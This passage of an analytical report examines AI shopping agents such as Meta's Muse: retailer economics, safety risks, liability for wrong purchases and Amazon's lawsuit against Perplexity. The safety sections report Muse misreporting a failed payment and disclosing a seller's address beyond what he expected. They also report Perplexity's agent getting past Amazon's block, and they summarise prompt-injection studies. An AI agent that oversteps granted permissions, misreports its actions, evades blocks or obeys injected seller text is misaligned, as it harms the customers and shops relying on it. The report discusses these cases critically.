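This simplifies to s(m + a) − (a + f). The retailer gains by admitting the agent if the result is above zero, that is, if s is greater than (a + f) / (m + a).

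Suppose the profit on an order is $4 and the fee is $1. To make money, a retailer that loses $2.50 in advertising per order needs new sales to make up more than about 54% of the agent's orders ($3.50 divided by $6.50). If it loses $0.50, it needs more than about 33% ($1.50 divided by $4.50).

If 40 of every 100 orders from the agent are new sales, each retailer earns $120 on those 40. On the other 60, the retailer with more advertising loses $210, which leaves it $90 worse off overall. The other retailer loses $90 on them and comes out $30 ahead. The two could therefore reach opposite decisions even if they agreed on how many new customers agents bring.

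These amounts are fairly close to Amazon's and Walmart's. At the ratios above, a $20 order would bring in about $2.50 in advertising revenue at Amazon and $0.85 at Walmart. The $2.50 case resembles Amazon if it lost all advertising revenue on orders placed by agents. The $0.50 case resembles Walmart if it kept some of that revenue, for example by including sponsored products in what it sends to agents. The $4 profit is a guess, since neither company publishes its profit on a typical order.

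The size of the order doesn't change the thresholds if profit, advertising and the fee all grow in proportion to it. On a $200 order, with all three amounts ten times larger, the thresholds would still be 54% and 33%.

Losing impulse purchases has the same effect as losing advertising. If an order would have included another $0.75 of profit from batteries or chocolates, the low-advertising retailer loses $1.25 per order and needs 43% new sales instead of 33%. A retailer that earns little from advertising but a lot from impulse purchases could therefore have nearly as much reason to be careful as one that sells a lot of advertising.

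Retailers can also influence how much they gain or lose. Walmart allows agents that register and follow its terms, and Muse shops there through Walmart's own assistant, Sparky. It isn't clear whether Sparky recommends sponsored products to Muse, but if it does, Walmart may keep some of its advertising income. Brands would presumably pay less for these recommendations unless they could see that they changed what customers bought.

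### When a blocked customer goes to a rival

So far the model assumes that when a retailer blocks a regular customer's agent, the customer will come back and order in person, but some won't. If Amazon blocks Muse, a person used to asking it for paper towels might let it buy them from Walmart instead. Amazon would then lose an order that it already had.

Let r be the share of regular customers who react this way. The retailer keeps their orders only if it admits the agent, so the model counts those orders as new sales. The table shows how much the retailer then needs in other new sales to make admitting the agent profitable.

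| Regular customers who buy from a rival when blocked | New sales needed if an agent's order loses $2.50 of advertising | New sales needed if it loses $0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 33% |
| 10% | 49% | 26% |
| 25% | 38% | 11% |
| 50% | 8% | None |

If half of the blocked customers left, almost any retailer would do better to admit agents, but losing 10% would hardly affect the decision. Amazon probably loses a smaller share than most retailers, because its customers pay for Prime and have a reason to use it. A Prime member who gets the blocking notice can open Amazon's app and order paper towels in a minute. Amazon doesn't appear to have published how many do this.

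The effect could grow with time. In September 2026 most Muse users had been using it for less than two weeks and were probably still used to shopping without it. A customer who has used an agent for household shopping for a year may not want to go back to searching for products just to buy from one retailer.

One retailer's decision also affects the others. When Amazon blocks Muse, some of the orders Muse would have placed there go to Walmart, which raises the share of new sales at Walmart and makes its open policy more profitable. Blocking also costs Amazon more when Walmart is open, because customers can send their agent there instead. More than 150 million customers visit Walmart's stores or website every week, according to D'Innocenzio. Few of Muse's users can be new to Walmart, so Walmart's gains are more likely to come from orders that regular customers would otherwise have placed elsewhere.

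A few extra orders probably add little cost for Walmart or Home Depot, because both fill most of their online orders from stores whose buildings and staff they already pay for. Walmart's stores fill more than 80% of its online orders in the United States, as D'Innocenzio also reported, and Home Depot told investors that its stores handle over half of its own. If the customer collects an order in person, the store also gets another chance to sell the batteries.

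To keep customers who like shopping with AI, Amazon can offer its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, instead of relying on outside agents. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that more than 350 million people had used the assistant in a year. He also said that shoppers who click on a sponsored prompt, an advertisement in the form of a suggested question, buy 48% more often and spend 21% more. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Shopping Bot, So Zuckerberg Cut A Deal* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reported both claims. People who click on an advertisement for a coffee machine are probably already more interested in coffee machines, so the advertisement doesn't explain the whole difference. But the figures suggest that Amazon can sell advertising inside its own AI assistant.

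### What agents' makers might charge

Zuckerberg told CNBC on 24 September that Meta's planned fee on Muse's sales will be small. He named Walmart, Wayfair and Sephora as retail partners. Tiarsmith reported that Meta did not disclose the percentage. Walmart doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it pays a fee.

In the survey behind the report *The Agent Advantage*, PYMNTS found that 80% of merchants expect to pay a fee or commission on sales through agents. The figure doesn't show how much they would be willing to pay, and a merchant who expects to pay 2% might refuse to pay 10%. Some merchants may also have been thinking of the commissions they already pay to marketplaces.

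PYMNTS's research arm ran both this survey and the separate one that found only 15% of merchants had product data ready for agents to read. PYMNTS publishes trade news about payments and retail, and sells advertising and partnerships to companies in that business. It also runs a regular series on AI shopping and has some interest in making the subject look important. Its numbers are still useful, but they are better evidence of how merchants feel than of how much money is involved.

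If the merchants in the two reports were at all similar, the gap between 80% and 15% means that many expect to pay a fee without being ready to receive orders. The exact number is unknown because the figures come from separate reports. These merchants can't gain much from agents yet. Walmart, Home Depot and Amazon all have large, well-organised catalogues, so this problem affects smaller shops more.

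In the model, the most a retailer can afford to pay the agent's maker depends on how many of the agent's orders are new sales and how much advertising money the retailer loses. If 40% of the orders are new, the retailer that loses $0.50 in advertising breaks even at a fee of $1.30 per order, and the one that loses $2.50 breaks even at $0.10. If only 20% are new, the second retailer loses $1.20 per order even without a fee, so the agent's maker would have to pay it that much for it to break even.

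Jassy's "fair exchange of value" may therefore mean more than a low commission. Amazon may want Meta to make up for lost advertising revenue, either in cash or by showing sponsored products to Muse's users.

A fee to Meta may also replace some of a retailer's advertising costs. Retailers already pay search engines and social networks, including Meta's own, to bring them customers. If Walmart would have spent $1.50 on advertising to win an order, paying Meta a $1 fee instead saves it 50 cents. This saving applies only to new sales, because regular customers would have come to Walmart without advertising. A fee on their orders would be an added cost.

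For Home Depot, how Meta calculates any fee could matter more than advertising. Suppose a contractor's drywall order comes to $520, with $60 of profit and only $2 of advertising at stake. With a flat fee of $1, Home Depot would gain from admitting Muse if more than 5% of such orders were new. With a 5% commission, the fee would be $26 and the threshold would rise to 45%. Neither Home Depot nor Meta appears to have said whether a fee is part of their talks.

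A commission could also affect the customer. If only some shops pay Meta, it earns more when Muse buys from those shops, even if another shop is cheaper. A commission based on order value would give Meta a reason to prefer expensive products. There doesn't seem to be public evidence that Muse favours paying shops or expensive products.

### Walmart's test inside ChatGPT

The best evidence on whether shoppers buy more through AI comes from Walmart, and the results were disappointing. In November 2025, Walmart began offering about 200,000 products through OpenAI's Instant Checkout. It could compare shoppers who used Instant Checkout with those who clicked a link in ChatGPT and paid on Walmart's own website.

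Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive in charge of product and design, told WIRED in March 2026 that visits inside ChatGPT ended in a purchase only a third as often as visits by shoppers who clicked through. Danker called the in-chat experience "unsatisfying" and said Walmart was moving away from it, according to Search Engine Land.

Danker's criticism is somewhat credible because Walmart had been the first partner for Instant Checkout, as PPC Land's *Walmart's ChatGPT checkout flopped. Here's what comes next* pointed out. Companies rarely volunteer bad results about their own launches. But Walmart was about to replace Instant Checkout with a version that used its own software, so the result also suited its plans.

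Walmart doesn't seem to have assigned shoppers to the two checkouts at random in this test. People who click through to a shop have already shown some interest in buying, while someone who asks ChatGPT about air fryers and sees a button to buy one may only want to know what an air fryer does. The products available in the chat may also have been different. It is unclear what Walmart counted as a visit inside ChatGPT, and a broad definition would lower the measured conversion rate.

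The result is even harder to apply to Muse. Instant Checkout let people buy products within a chat, whereas Muse shops for customers who have usually decided to buy something. Muse's customers also use their existing Walmart accounts and pay with a saved card. These differences should raise Muse's conversion rate, but Walmart doesn't appear to have published any figures for it yet.

The test helps explain why Walmart put Sparky inside ChatGPT and later had Muse shop through Sparky too. OpenAI also pulled back from its own checkout and concentrated on helping people find products, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). The clothing company Gap moved towards checkout inside chats, while Shopify let its merchants sell through ChatGPT and Gemini but kept the checkout on their own sites. Axios concluded in March that AI was shaping what people bought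 more than where they paid.

### Shoppers who arrive from an AI assistant

Results look much better when people start with an AI assistant and then visit the shop. Walmart has found that these shoppers are more likely to buy, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Sees Higher Conversion Rates From AI Shoppers* (2026), published on 8 December. Three days after Thanksgiving, Scott (2026) reported in *AI Shopping Traffic Converts 74% Better Than Traditional Browsing* that holiday visits from AI tools were 74% more likely than other visits to end in a purchase. Total online sales on Thanksgiving reached a record $7.1 billion.

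Scott's short article appeared in a small outlet. Its figures probably come from Adobe, which publishes similar numbers every holiday season and sells retailers the software that measures them. The figures cover American shops in general, although the headline mentions Walmart.

A higher conversion rate doesn't necessarily mean more sales. Suppose a group of shoppers comparing televisions visits a retailer's website 1,000 times and places 30 orders, a conversion rate of 3%. The next year, the same shoppers do some of the comparing in ChatGPT, so they visit the website only 575 times but still place 30 orders. The conversion rate is now 5.2%, which is 74% higher, but the retailer has sold the same number of televisions and lost 425 visits on which it could have shown advertisements.

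PYMNTS explains Walmart's result by saying that many of these shoppers have already made up their minds by the time they reach Walmart. They may well have chosen Walmart because the assistant suggested it, which would make their purchases new sales, or they may have been Walmart customers all along. The conversion rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

The Thanksgiving record is even weaker evidence about agents. Online spending tends to rise each year, partly because prices do, so the record could have happened without AI. Walmart had opened its gateway to Muse only two or three days before the holiday. Visits from AI tools also include people who clicked a link in a chatbot's answer and then shopped as usual, so the figures don't measure how much agents bought on their own.

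Walmart's figures for Sparky are also encouraging but have a similar weakness. Shoppers who use Sparky have 40% larger baskets, according to Best (2026) in *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals*. Best reported this as an effect of Sparky, but people may be more likely to ask for help when they have a lot to buy, such as when planning a children's birthday party.

At Lowe's, Home Depot's main competitor, customers who use the store's assistant, Mylow, are three times more likely to buy, PYMNTS reported. But someone who asks how to fix a leaking tap probably already needs parts, so the assistant may not account for the whole difference. Both this result and Walmart's also come from the retailers' own assistants, used within their own shops. They give Walmart and Lowe's a reason to promote those assistants, but don't show that an outside agent would produce the same increase.

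A retailer could measure new sales directly. For instance, Walmart could give Agent Profiles to a random half of the customers who ask for one and make the others wait two months. If the first group spent an average of $310 each over those two months, with or without an agent, and the second spent $300, agents would have added $10 per customer. Walmart would then compare that with what it lost in advertising and fees. Large online retailers run experiments like this all the time, so Walmart and Amazon may already know much more than they have published.

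Until one of them publishes such a result, any estimate of the share of new sales is close to a guess. The share seems unlikely to be above half at Amazon, where most online shoppers already have an account, so Amazon's caution looks financially sensible in the short run. Walmart needs a smaller share and could gain customers whose agents Amazon blocks, so opening up is a reasonable bet for it.

### What the companies say and what others infer

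The reasons the three companies have given for their policies are mostly about customers. None has publicly said that its policy is meant to protect or increase its profits.

| Retailer | Reasons it has stated | Reasons that others infer |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Transparency, security, control and convenience for customers who use agents | Winning sales from competitors |
| Home Depot | Taking part early and seeing what customers respond to, which it said about AI shopping in general | Analysts seem to have said little |
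| Amazon | Openness, security, privacy and a good experience for customers. Since November, also a "fair exchange of value" | Protecting its advertising and its direct contact with customers |

The inference about Amazon is the best supported. Tiarsmith argued that Amazon's advertising business depends on people looking for products there, and that an outside agent that takes over the search threatens that business. This shows that Amazon has a financial motive, but its security concerns could also be sincere. Herrera's report that Amazon's executives worried about losing advertising income is more direct evidence, and it fits the size of Amazon's advertising business.

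PYMNTS described the higher conversion rate as an opening for Walmart to gain market share. The parts of Walmart's October announcement that the press quoted don't mention that aim, though any retailer would welcome it. The commercial motive is compatible with the stated one, because a spending limit gives more control to customers who want to use an agent, and Walmart gets their orders.

International Business Times attributed the difference between Amazon and Walmart to who controls the agent. This fits the financial explanation quite well, because a retailer that controls the agent can keep its advertising and doesn't have to pay anyone a commission. International Business Times also noted that neither approach has yet shown that shoppers are ready to let an agent pay.

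Walmart's shares rose 2.88% and Amazon's fell 3.55% between the opening of trading on 21 September, the morning after Amazon blocked Muse, and the close on the 23rd. Tiarsmith presented this as investors' response to the block and to Meta's deal with Walmart. But by Tiarsmith's own dates, Zuckerberg named Walmart as a partner on the 24th, after that period had ended. Zuckerberg also named Wayfair, whose shares had fallen by more than 5% in a week.

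Share prices move for many reasons, especially at Amazon, where cloud computing earned most of the operating profit in the following quarterly report. That report is inconclusive too. Amazon's online store sales grew by just 2% between July and September, the slowest rate since early 2023, according to 鲍 in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. But the block was in force for only the last ten days of that period, and the change in Prime Day's date explains much of the slowdown. The results for the last three months of 2026 will be a better test, although the holiday season will make the effect of one agent hard to isolate.

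Meta's shares reacted far more strongly, rising 37% in a month. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence noted that the company had gained $500 billion in market value in the three weeks after Muse's launch. Investors evidently expect Muse to earn a lot of money. Some of it would have to come from retailers, through fees or by drawing away advertising that brands now buy from Amazon and Walmart.

Forecasts for the whole market point the same way but are less reliable. The consulting firm McKinsey estimates that agents could "orchestrate" between $900 billion and $1 trillion of American retail revenue by 2030, according to International Business Times. But McKinsey sells retailers advice on this kind of change, and "orchestrate" could include purchases that an agent merely suggested.

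The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, by contrast, said on 21 September that he suspected everyone would start blocking everyone. Blocking would then have cost Amazon less, but by early December his prediction hadn't come true, and even Amazon was negotiating with Meta.

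## Are outside agents a danger to shoppers, and who pays for a wrong purchase?

Amazon has a financial motive for shutting out agents, but its safety concerns could still be valid. It called Meta's Muse a safety risk when it blocked the agent (Fielding, 2026, *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*). The same week, a group of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

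These warnings cover three risks. Someone could steal the passwords or card details that an agent uses, a dishonest seller could mislead the agent through text or images on a page, or the agent could buy the wrong size, quantity or product. The best-documented incidents with Muse so far are mistakes. No theft of passwords or card details through Muse appears to have become public by early December, though the agent is only three months old.

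### Stolen passwords and card details

Meta hides shop passwords from Muse's AI model, but someone who takes over a customer's Muse account can still have Muse sign in and place an order.

Retailers' own agents have a similar weakness. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* asks what happens if someone breaks into an Amazon account that lets Alexa for Shopping buy things. Aaron Painter, whose company Nametag sells identity checks and could benefit from this concern, told Kiplinger that shops verify customers when they sign in but not afterwards. Amazon would still face this risk if it kept Muse out.

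Card numbers are easier to protect. Link provides single-use numbers, and Walmart hides card details. But someone who controls the agent can still spend the customer's money without ever seeing the card.

Customers who give an agent their bank login take a bigger risk. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report on a November banking conference, noted that the agent could get more access to the bank account than the purchase requires.

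### Pages that mislead the agent

An agent's model reads the customer's request and the seller's product description together. If the description contains an instruction to the agent, a poorly defended model may follow it as though the customer had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A seller can also deceive an agent with ordinary false claims, such as invented awards.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, tests AI agents in a simulated market where some shop for invented customers and others sell for invented businesses. The customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and pay. Because the researchers know what each customer wants, they can compare each purchase with the best one available.

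Some models resisted manipulation much better than others. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt, while OpenAI's GPT-4o sent all its payments to the manipulative businesses when they used prompt injection. Honest sellers could also benefit from agents' poor judgement. All the models tended to accept the first offer, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

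In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) studied how agents choose products when nobody is attacking them. They built a mock online shop and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, reviews and labels. Because the changes were random, if a model picks the same paper towels more often when they are in the top row, the position must be the reason.

The models favoured products in the top row, but different models favoured different columns. They chose products less often when these were labelled "sponsored" and more often when the shop endorsed them. In some cases, a seller's AI could win a much larger share of sales by making small changes to a product's description. A seller can therefore influence an agent without lying or hacking, and a customer who switches agents may end up with different products.

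Both studies used models from 2025 and neither tested Muse, so their numbers are a poor guide to how often agents go wrong now. Newer models are much more capable and probably harder to fool, although dishonest sellers will also adapt. Meta doesn't appear to have published a comparable test of shopping with Muse.

Sentinel, the program that checks what Muse sends out, might stop a password from going to a strange address, but an order for overpriced paper towels at a real shop looks much like any other order. Walmart's gateway probably reduces the risk by giving agents product data instead of web pages, but marketplace sellers write some of that data, so Walmart still has to screen it.

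### Honest mistakes

Customers leave a lot unsaid when they ask for something. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), AI agents imitated human participants and did the same shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's assistant at the time. An agent and a human chose the same product in only 1.3% of cases. This suggests that an agent given a general description of a customer can't reliably guess what that customer would pick. A different choice wasn't necessarily a wrong one, though, because Amazon sells many similar products and two people might rarely agree either.

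In tasks that let them leave without buying, the agents also put a product in the cart in 76 of 80 sessions. An agent may treat buying something as the way to finish its task, even when the customer would have preferred to wait.

Muse made a more expensive mistake within days of its launch. A reporter for The Information asked it to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica and described the result in *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*. According to Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a machine-written summary of that report, Muse told the reporter the payment had failed when the card had been charged. After the reporter showed it a screenshot of the charge, Muse produced a confirmation number, but it had booked two rooms for the same stay. Hotel staff cancelled one, saving the reporter another $408 plus taxes and fees.

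An agent on the browser route has to work out from the page whether a payment succeeded, and if it wrongly concludes that the payment failed, it may pay again. On a machine route, the agent can attach a reference number to each order, so the shop treats a second request with the same number as a repeat and charges only once.

In the other well-known incident, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, used Muse to help sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price with a buyer, sent him Robb's home address and told him Robb was there, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which retells a Guardian report. Robb did not know about the visit, and the buyer, who had brought his wife and daughter, waited outside the building for 20 minutes.

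Robb said he had entered the address as the pickup location but had never allowed Muse to give it to buyers. Muse later wrote, "I never asked for consent," but this is weak evidence because AI models often explain their own behaviour incorrectly. Sood (2026) noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

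A later account makes it more likely that this was a misunderstanding. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Robb had given Muse standing permission to reply to messages but expected it to ask again before arranging a visit. Muse seems to have treated permission to reply as permission to agree to things. A Walmart customer who lets an agent buy up to a limit without asking gives it a similar standing permission.

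### What the safeguards prevent

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden card details | The agent can't leak a card number | The agent can still spend money on the card |
| Signing in on the retailer's own page | The agent's maker doesn't hold the shop password | Someone who takes over the agent can still use it to order |
| Approval of every order | Orders that the customer can see are wrong | Mistakes that the cart doesn't show, or that the customer overlooks |
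| Spending limit | Orders above the limit | Wrong orders below the limit |
| Blocking the agent | All three risks at that shop, if the block works | The same risks at other shops |

Approval helps most with mistakes that are easy to see, such as 12 packs of paper towels instead of one. It helps less when a seller has steered the agent, because the customer sees a reasonable product at a reasonable price but not the better one the agent passed over. It might not have prevented the second hotel room either, if Muse treated the new attempt as part of a booking the reporter had already approved.

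A spending limit works even when the customer isn't paying attention, but it blocks orders based on their cost, whether or not they are correct.

Blocking Muse removes all three risks from Amazon's store if Amazon recognises every visit. But customers who gave Muse their Amazon password before the block remain exposed until they change it or delete it from Muse. Some customers will also send Muse to a smaller shop that may be worse at handling fraud and returns.

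Four of the biggest American banks adopted a narrower measure in October, when they began turning away agents that use a customer's login, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Outside agents can see customers' accounts, but they can't move money on their own. Amazon could similarly let agents search and fill a cart but require customers to check out in its app. If customers also authorised the agent on Amazon's own page, Meta would no longer need their passwords.

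This would deal with most of the danger to shoppers. Amazon's best reply is that it couldn't offer limited access to an agent that came without notice and didn't identify itself. That is a good reason for a temporary block, but a weaker one for keeping agents out once their makers agree to cooperate.

### A $90 mistake within a $100 limit

Suppose a Walmart customer gives Muse a $100 limit and lets it buy without asking. The customer requests men's work boots in size 10, and Muse orders a $90 pair in a women's size 10. Every safeguard works as designed, but none prevents the mistake, because the order is below the limit and the card details stay hidden.

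A customer whose agent buys the wrong $90 boots should first try to return them. Walmart has committed to applying its returns process even when an agent doesn't act as the customer intended, so the customer should get the $90 back if the boots are unworn. Walmart or the marketplace seller then bears the cost of handling the return and any loss in the boots' value. If the customer missed a day's work because they had no boots, Walmart probably wouldn't pay for that. According to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, Walmart's general terms exclude liability for indirect losses and send disputes to individual arbitration instead of court.

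The returns process may not help with items the shop doesn't take back, such as a personalised gift with the wrong name on it. Home Depot doesn't appear to have said how it would treat an agent's mistakes, though its ordinary returns policy presumably applies.

### Disputing the charge

If the shop refuses a refund, the customer can turn to the bank that issued the card. American law limits a credit card holder's liability for "unauthorized use" to $50. But *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a rule from the federal consumer finance regulator (CFPB), defines use as unauthorized only if the person who made it had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit.

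Under the regulator's official commentary, a cardholder who gives a card to a relative or coworker is liable if that person goes beyond what the cardholder authorized, unless the cardholder has already told the card issuer that the person may no longer use it. If the same rule applies to Muse, the customer owes the full $90.

A law firm and a banking trade group disagree about how clear it is who pays for an agent's wrong purchase. The law firm Goodwin, in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), considers the question largely settled between customers and their banks, with customers responsible for what follows when they give their payment credentials to a person or to software. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) calls it "at best, unclear" whether letting an agent buy things gives the agent legal authority.

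For the boots, Goodwin's view is more convincing, because the customer allowed Muse to buy boots. The doubts are more convincing if a dishonest seller hijacked the agent. The regulator's commentary treats a transaction initiated through fraud as unauthorised, and the customer could argue that the seller, not Muse, was behind the order. The bankers' association raises the question of hijacked agents but doesn't answer it.

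Credit card holders can also dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Walmart sent what Muse requested, so the customer can't easily argue that the boots differed from the order. The customer could more easily argue that they never accepted the boots if they refused the delivery or promptly tried to return them.

If the dispute succeeds, the shop usually bears the loss, and too many disputes can lead to penalties or even stop it from taking cards. Goodwin expects some customers to dispute a charge merely because they dislike what an agent chose. This supports Amazon's complaint that shops pay for agents' mistakes, although Goodwin notes that large merchants can shift the risk to the agent's maker by contract. Amazon is large enough to ask Meta for such a contract.

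Debit cards offer less protection. The law normally limits losses from unauthorised transfers to $50 if the customer reports them within two days, and to $500 within 60 days. But according to Goodwin, the law presumes that customers authorised a payment if they gave an agent their credentials, even if the agent did something they didn't intend. The right to dispute a charge for goods the customer didn't accept comes from credit card law, so it doesn't cover debit cards. The card networks' rules add some protection for both kinds of card.

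Painter suggests giving the agent a separate bank account with a small balance, which limits the damage from a theft or a run of bad orders. For a single wrong purchase, though, a credit card is probably safer than a debit card linked to that account.

Customers who stop trusting an agent should also tell their bank. Deleting Muse's profile at Walmart stops its purchases there, but the bank may not find out, and the customer's liability can depend on whether the bank knew. For unauthorised debit transfers, the customer only has to take reasonable steps to inform the bank, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. The bank can't ask customers to give up their rights under that Act.

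American Express has gone further than the law requires. Its page *The next generation of commerce* describes a future service that would cover purchases in which an agent departs from the customer's recorded request. The service may have started by 12 November, when Kiplinger reported that American Express was the only card provider offering protection against agents' wrong purchases.

The cover applies only if the agent is registered with American Express and sends it the customer's confirmed request, and the customer first tries to return the item where possible. American Express may reject claims about subjective requests, such as one for the "best" boots, but a request for men's size 10 is easy to check. The cover may not apply at Walmart, because Muse pays there with a card saved in the Walmart account and may not send American Express the request.

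| What happens with the $90 order | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The shop accepts the return | Walmart or the marketplace seller, for handling and any loss in value |
| No return, credit card | The customer, unless a dispute succeeds. Then usually the shop |
| No return, debit card | The customer |
| No return, American Express cover applies | American Express |

### Can the customer make Meta pay?

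Meta doesn't appear to have promised refunds for purchases that Muse gets wrong. The payment laws don't settle disputes between a customer and an agent's maker, so Goodwin expects courts to look at what the customer said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

A court would first have to decide whether the agent stayed within the authority it was given, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). That is fairly simple if the customer asked for men's boots. If the customer asked only for "size 10 work boots", Meta could argue that Muse followed the request exactly. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight meeting every stated condition but practically useless, because the one-hour connection leaves too little time to clear customs and recheck bags.

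Few people would go that far to recover $90. Many online services require individual arbitration. Participants at a symposium of the bankers' association doubted that many consumers would bring small claims against the makers of agents.

At the November conference, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI companies should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. An advantage of this proposal is that the company that pays can also fix the software. But Meta would then have to distinguish real mistakes from shoppers changing their minds, and would probably make Muse ask for approval more often.

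Better records would help with that. Six banks want every agent purchase to carry a verifiable record of what the customer asked for, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). Google's Agent Payments Protocol can already store signed versions of the request and the final cart. In the boots case, comparing the two would show that Muse made the mistake. But the protocol doesn't determine who should pay for it, as Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out.

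New rules don't seem close. As of November, the payment disputes company Chargeflow had found no guidance on AI agents from the federal consumer finance regulator. It also reported that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that this was not the time for new laws on agents, though he warned companies not to use agents to escape blame. A customer who wants the $90 back from Meta would therefore have to rely on existing law and the record of their conversation with Muse.

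## Does a customer's permission entitle an agent to enter?

A customer who sends Muse to buy paper towels from Amazon gives it permission to use their account, but Amazon refuses it permission to use the store. American courts have not settled whether the customer's permission or Amazon's refusal prevails. The leading case is Amazon's suit against Perplexity over the agent in the Comet browser, and Perplexity has won the most important ruling so far.

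### The argument from the customer's choice

Perplexity made the agent makers' argument most fully in a November 2025 blog post. It wrote that Amazon did not believe in people's "right to hire labor, to have an assistant or an employee", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*. Perplexity also argued that an agent differs from a crawler or scraper because the agent belongs to the user.

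A customer may sign in to Amazon and buy paper towels, and a neighbour can do the typing if the customer has a broken wrist. Gruber (2026), in *Amazon Blocks Meta’s Muse AI Assistant*, pointed out that Amazon wouldn't stop a human assistant from shopping for an employer, and seemingly couldn't. Customers also shop with the help of software, such as browsers that fill in addresses and card numbers, and screen readers that read pages aloud to blind customers. Since people and software may both help already, it is hard to see why software may not do what a human helper does. Amazon still gets an order from a customer it has already accepted, and blocking the agent stops that customer from shopping the way they prefer.

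Perplexity also "demands the right to offer" shopping by agent, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon and Perplexity Clash Over Use of Third-Party AI Shopping Agents*. A right for Perplexity doesn't follow from the customer's freedom to choose, since customers can be free to pick their tools without every toolmaker having a right to enter.

Meta does not seem to have argued publicly that a customer's permission entitles Muse to enter. Zuckerberg said in October that not everyone wants to be an early adopter, which implies that retailers decide whether to admit agents. Gruber suspects that Meta keeps other companies' agents off Facebook and Instagram, which would make it harder for Meta to argue otherwise.

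### The retailer's answer

Amazon argues that customers can share their accounts but can't grant access to Amazon's computers. In its complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), Amazon wrote that it doesn't matter that Perplexity's "trespass involves code rather than a lockpick".

The comparison with a human assistant doesn't fully refute this answer. Gym members may hire any personal trainer they like, but many gyms don't let outside trainers work on their premises, and a member's permission can't override that rule because it covers only what belongs to the member.

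Scale also matters, because the neighbour shops for one person, while Meta runs an agent for millions and could learn a great deal about Amazon's prices and sales. Gruber expected Amazon to make this argument and to show little interest in the philosophical debate. But the argument supports limiting what Meta may do with the data, which Amazon could do without blocking Muse.

Perplexity's blog post compared its agent to a hired assistant, who is a separate person entering the shop, so the shop could object. A browser, by contrast, is only the means by which the customer enters. In court, Perplexity compared the agent to Apple's Safari browser filling in payment details, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the agent as behaving like an efficient human shopper.

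### What Amazon accused Perplexity of

According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not allowed to shop in Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to add the line of identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent.

On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet's agent out of customers' accounts. According to the complaint, Perplexity released within 24 hours a version that got past it (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, sent its formal letter on 31 October and sued in early November. The letter cited press reports that attackers could hijack Comet's agent, and Amazon (2025) argued that such risks were harder to manage when an agent hid its identity.

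Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Prosecutors can use the Act, and so can companies that have suffered losses. To win, Amazon has to show that Perplexity:

- intentionally accessed a computer
- had no authorisation to do so, or exceeded the authorisation it had
- obtained information from the computer
- caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year

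Amazon also sued under a similar Californian law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which defines access more broadly.

### The March order against Perplexity

A lawsuit like this can take years, so Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. The court had to consider whether Amazon would probably win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, which side an order would hurt more, and what would serve the public.

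On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, a federal district judge in San Francisco, found for Amazon on all four. Her order barred Perplexity from using its agent in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site, according to MLex's *Amazon wins injunction against Perplexity AI in US litigation* (2026). MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reports that she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. So in her view Amazon's refusal probably outweighed the customer's consent, though she considered it a close question.

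In *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service* (McCarthy, 2026), the lawyer Kieran McCarthy criticised the order for skipping the new part of the problem. Chesney had not analysed whether an agent is more like a browser or a human assistant with a borrowed password, or whether it matters that the agent carries out a customer's instructions instead of just collecting data.

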